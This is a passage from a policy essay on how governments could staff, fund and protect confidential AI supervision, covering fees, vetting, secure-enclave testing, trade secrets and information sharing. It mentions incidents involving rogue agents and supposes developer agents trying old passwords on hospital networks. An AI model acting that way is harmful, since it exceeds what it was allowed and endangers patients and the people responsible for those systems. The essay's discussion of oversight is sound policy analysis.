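| US testing center | Unclear, but small | $10 million a year | Ordinary federal scale stops just below $200,000 |
| EU AI Office | 145, about 72 in enforcement | €46.5 million in a 2025 account | Fixed EU pay scales |

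Britain's AI Security Institute pays far more than the rest of the civil service by adding a technical allowance to the usual salary. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, lists a base salary of £74,605 at the top technical level and an allowance of £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay. The institute's success in hiring suggests that the allowance helps.

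The institute's pay is far below the developers'. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, on top of salaries. That is more than seven times the institute's top technical salary of about $196,000. A few very large awards probably raise OpenAI's average, and shares can lose their value, but a government can't close a gap of this size with allowances.

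Some people accept the British institute's lower pay because it offers them unreleased models to study, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. Wills suggests that governments can also attract people by giving them real decisions to make. This would work better for a regulator with power over model releases than for the institute, which can only advise.

Keeping these people is another problem. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, now describes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as the institute's former chief scientist and former research director. Governments also recruit from one another. Transformer found that at least two people had left the EU AI Office for the British institute in 2025. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in Dagens PS, attributes much of the EU's slow hiring to its rigid pay scales.

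### What five teams would cost

Governments could afford a team of supervisors for each leading developer. Suppose a government assigned 15 to 20 people to each of five companies, slightly fewer than the New York Fed had for each of its largest firms. It would need 75 to 100 people. If each cost $400,000 a year, including salary, pension, office space and support, the total would be:

- 75 × $400,000 = $30 million
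- 100 × $400,000 = $40 million

This is three to four times the American center's whole budget, but less than half of the British institute's. At the same cost per person, the American center's budget would cover 25 people, or five per developer, with nothing left for computers. The estimate excludes the computing power supervisors would need for their own tests, which could be expensive.

If experts cost twice as much, the five teams would cost $60 million to $80 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on their evaluation partnership, so the industry evidently thinks that examining AI companies is worth this much. It is harder to find 100 people able and willing to do the work than to find the money.

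A government could recover the cost from developers. If five companies split $30 million to $40 million equally, each would pay $6 million to $8 million a year. Fees like these are common in other industries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, gets nearly all its money from them.

The EU's experience shows that the formula for a supervision fee matters. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges very large online platforms for supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing. This would be a serious flaw in a fee on AI developers, which can lose money for years while their models become more dangerous. A fee based on revenue or computing power would be more dependable. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and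 TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

Fees carry some risk of capture, because a regulator with only five payers could lose a fifth of its income if one left the country. The legislature can reduce this risk by setting the fee formula itself and promising to cover any shortfall.

### Borrowed experts

Borrowing staff is quicker than building a permanent team. The British institute's careers page mentions consulting contracts and secondments, in which people work there while keeping a job elsewhere. An intelligence officer on secondment might spend a year designing cyber tests and then return to an agency that has to act on the results, so both organisations would learn from the arrangement.

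Secondments from developers are more awkward. An engineer from a frontier company would know better than almost anyone how to get the most out of a model. But if she expected to return, she would have a reason to be lenient with her employer, and she would see its rivals' secrets. Governments can avoid most of these problems by borrowing staff from universities, security agencies and industries that use AI, though their knowledge will be somewhat less current.

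Contractors can also start quickly, but they take much of what they learn with them when they leave. A good contract would require the contractor to hand over the test code, the full transcripts and a record of the methods that failed. It would also require the contractor to work alongside officials who could repeat the test without help.

New funding can also move existing experts from one government body to another. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain's October 2026 budget gave the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. The unit and the institute will compete for many of the same people.

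Security vetting shrinks the pool further. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But according to its careers page, the highest common level of clearance, Developed Vetting, usually requires at least ten years of recent residence in Britain. A researcher who moved from Toronto to London in 2026 could start testing models straight away, but would not normally qualify for this clearance until 2036. Until then, she might be the person best able to interpret a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but be unable to read the intelligence that explains why the test matters.

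### Regulators as targets

Vetting is slow because governments have good reasons to worry about who can read this material. On 8 April 2025 the OCC told Congress about a major security breach in which intruders had used an administrator's account to access staff emails, some containing highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Bloomberg reported that the intruders could read about 150,000 emails from about 100 officials' accounts and had been in the system for well over a year.

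Bloomberg also reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded by sending less information to the OCC electronically. American banks have little choice about being supervised and have dealt with the OCC for generations, yet these two hesitated to send it documents once they doubted that it could keep those documents secure. An AI developer with similar doubts could stop sharing information altogether if its agreement were purely voluntary.

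An AI regulator might hold even more dangerous material. AFP reports that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If a testing agency had found those flaws first, while measuring what a model could do, it would have recorded them in its test report. Until the flaws were fixed, anyone who stole that report could have used it to break into a large part of the web without stealing the model.

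A regulator can best protect confidential information by holding less of it. If officials read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices, or on a system that prevents them from saving copies, someone who breaks into the regulator's email will find only the officials' notes. However, the developer can then see which documents officials open and may guess what they suspect. Officials could disguise their interest by also requesting files they do not need.

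Deleting information helps too, but a regulator that deletes too much can no longer compare new models with old ones. For most purposes, it could keep the score, the method, the number of attempts and a short account of how the model failed, and delete the working attack code once the flaws were fixed. It might ask the developer to store the old transcripts and produce them on request, so that it could still re-examine them when new questions arose.

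Each extra copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that five governments each hold a copy, and each has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or nearly 10%. A developer that would trust any one of these governments might therefore refuse to supply all five.

### Testing a model without handing it over

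In principle, a government could test a model without having a copy of it or showing the developer the test. In March 2026, the American testing center began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would go roughly like this:

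1. The developer and the government agree on a program that will run the test and on what it may reveal at the end, such as a score.
2. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program inside the enclave, and both sides check that it is the one they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the government sends the encrypted questions. Only the agreed program can decrypt them.
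4. The program asks the questions, marks the answers, releases the score and erases everything else.

If the test had 500 secret questions about dangerous pathogens, the government might learn that the model answered 430 correctly. The developer would not see the questions, and the government would never hold the model's weights.

The government also needs to know that the developer supplied the right model. The program can compute a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number. If the model the developer releases has a different hash, officials will know that it isn't the one they tested, although the difference may be only a harmless update.

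This privacy makes test results harder to interpret, because testers see only a score. A model might fail 100 questions because the marking program rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Testers normally discover this by reading transcripts, but the transcripts would reveal the questions to any developer staff who saw them, and might reveal to the government how the model works. The two sides could agree to release a random sample of 20 transcripts to a few cleared officials.

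Enclaves work better for tests made up of questions than for tests of agents. A simulated cyberattack, for example, needs a whole network of computers, which is much harder to keep private from both sides. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, especially with physical access to the machine. A developer that hosts the test on its own computers has that access, so the government would still have to trust it not to extract the secrets.

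### Trade secrets and public records

Developers also need to know what the law will let officials do with their information. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Information normally remains a trade secret when a developer gives it to a government under a duty of confidence, but it permanently loses that status if the government publishes it.

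In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the law to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as national security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A developer that receives a demand for its weights could cite this article and argue that ordinary queries to the model would be enough.

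American law pushes officials towards secrecy. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. There is no comparable penalty for withholding harmless information, so a cautious official will withhold it.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but exempts confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court decided that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Many courts had previously required proof that publication would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer can now protect an embarrassing safety report much more easily, even if no competitor could use it. The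 exemption covers the results of the government's own tests less clearly, because the government did not obtain them from the company, but officials may be able to withhold them on other grounds, such as national security.

A promise of confidentiality is also hard to take back. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides. Congress decided in 1978 that the public should be able to see such data, and the company sued. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Constitution, so the government might have to pay compensation if the agency disclosed data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. The government would owe nothing for data submitted later, because Monsanto knew the new rules by then.

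For AI, this is a strong reason to decide before any reports arrive what will become public. A legislature could promise to protect model designs permanently but warn developers that it will publish their safety test results after two years. If it promises to keep everything secret, as California more or less did with its risk summaries, a later legislature may find it expensive to release reports that developers have already submitted.

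### What companies can refuse to give

Companies can withhold some information even from a regulator with strong powers. American companies can usually withhold confidential legal advice, and a developer that has its lawyers investigate an incident may be able to keep much of what they find private.

A company might be willing to show such a report to a regulator but not to everyone suing it. Most American appeals courts have held that a company that gives a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from other opponents. In 2006, Congress allowed banks to give privileged documents to their supervisors and still withhold them from anyone else. The same rule for AI developers would place almost no burden on the government, and could give it the company's most candid account of an incident.

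Free speech law limits what American states can make companies publish. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, and the state published the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. A law that made AI developers confidentially report facts, such as that an agent entered a hospital's network, should be much easier to defend in court than one that made them publish their views on whether AI might kill everyone.

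### Sharing between agencies and countries

An agency that promised confidentiality to get information may be unable to share it with other agencies. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows EU authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, but the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

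Suppose the AI Office learns from OpenAI's logs that the company's agents have been trying old passwords on hospital systems in Europe, and thinks that Australian hospitals may be next. Without such an agreement, it could warn Australia in general terms but could not simply send the logs. Australian officials would know they had a problem, but not which passwords or systems to check. The Commission could ask OpenAI for permission, and the company might well agree in an emergency, but it could also delay.

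Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for years by forming supervisory colleges for large international banks. In these groups, officials from the bank's home country and other countries where it operates exchange information under written agreements. A college for an AI developer might include American, British, EU and Australian officials, and decide in advance who receives which kind of report. It would need the cooperation of the United States, where most of the developers are, but the White House's attempt to test models before Britain could see them is not encouraging.

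Governments can avoid some of these restrictions by testing together. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. Anthropic had given both institutes access, so they could discuss the model with each other without breaking confidentiality. This approach works well for model tests but is less useful for incident reports, which a company usually sends to one government first.

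### Who corrects the regulator

Confidentiality makes developers more willing to share information, but it also prevents outside experts from correcting a regulator that misunderstands what they share. If an agency concludes from a badly designed test that a model can't help with a biological weapon, the biologists who could spot the mistake will probably never see the test. The developer might notice but has little reason to dispute a reassuring result.

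Confidentiality rules can make it hard even for the firm to dispute a regulator's findings in public. American banks generally may not disclose their confidential examination findings, so a bank that thinks its examiner has made a mistake can appeal to the regulator but can't ask independent economists to look at the evidence. In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court recognised that publishing safety data can be an effective check on an agency's decisions.

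The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies inside, and publishes the data. An engineer who thinks the dummies are unrealistic can use the data to argue that. AI regulators have better grounds than car regulators for keeping their test exercises secret, but they can much less often justify withholding the reasons for a decision. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions with such consequences for the public should be explained publicly.

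A regulator can open part of its work to criticism without exposing the dangerous part. The British institute has published Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and says that researchers around the world now use it. Outsiders can find bugs in how Inspect handles a model's answers without seeing the secret questions.

An agency that replaced a third of its exercises every year could also publish the retired ones with the models' transcripts, after removing anything still dangerous. Outside researchers would probably find mistakes in the retired exercises, and the agency could then check its current ones for the same mistakes.
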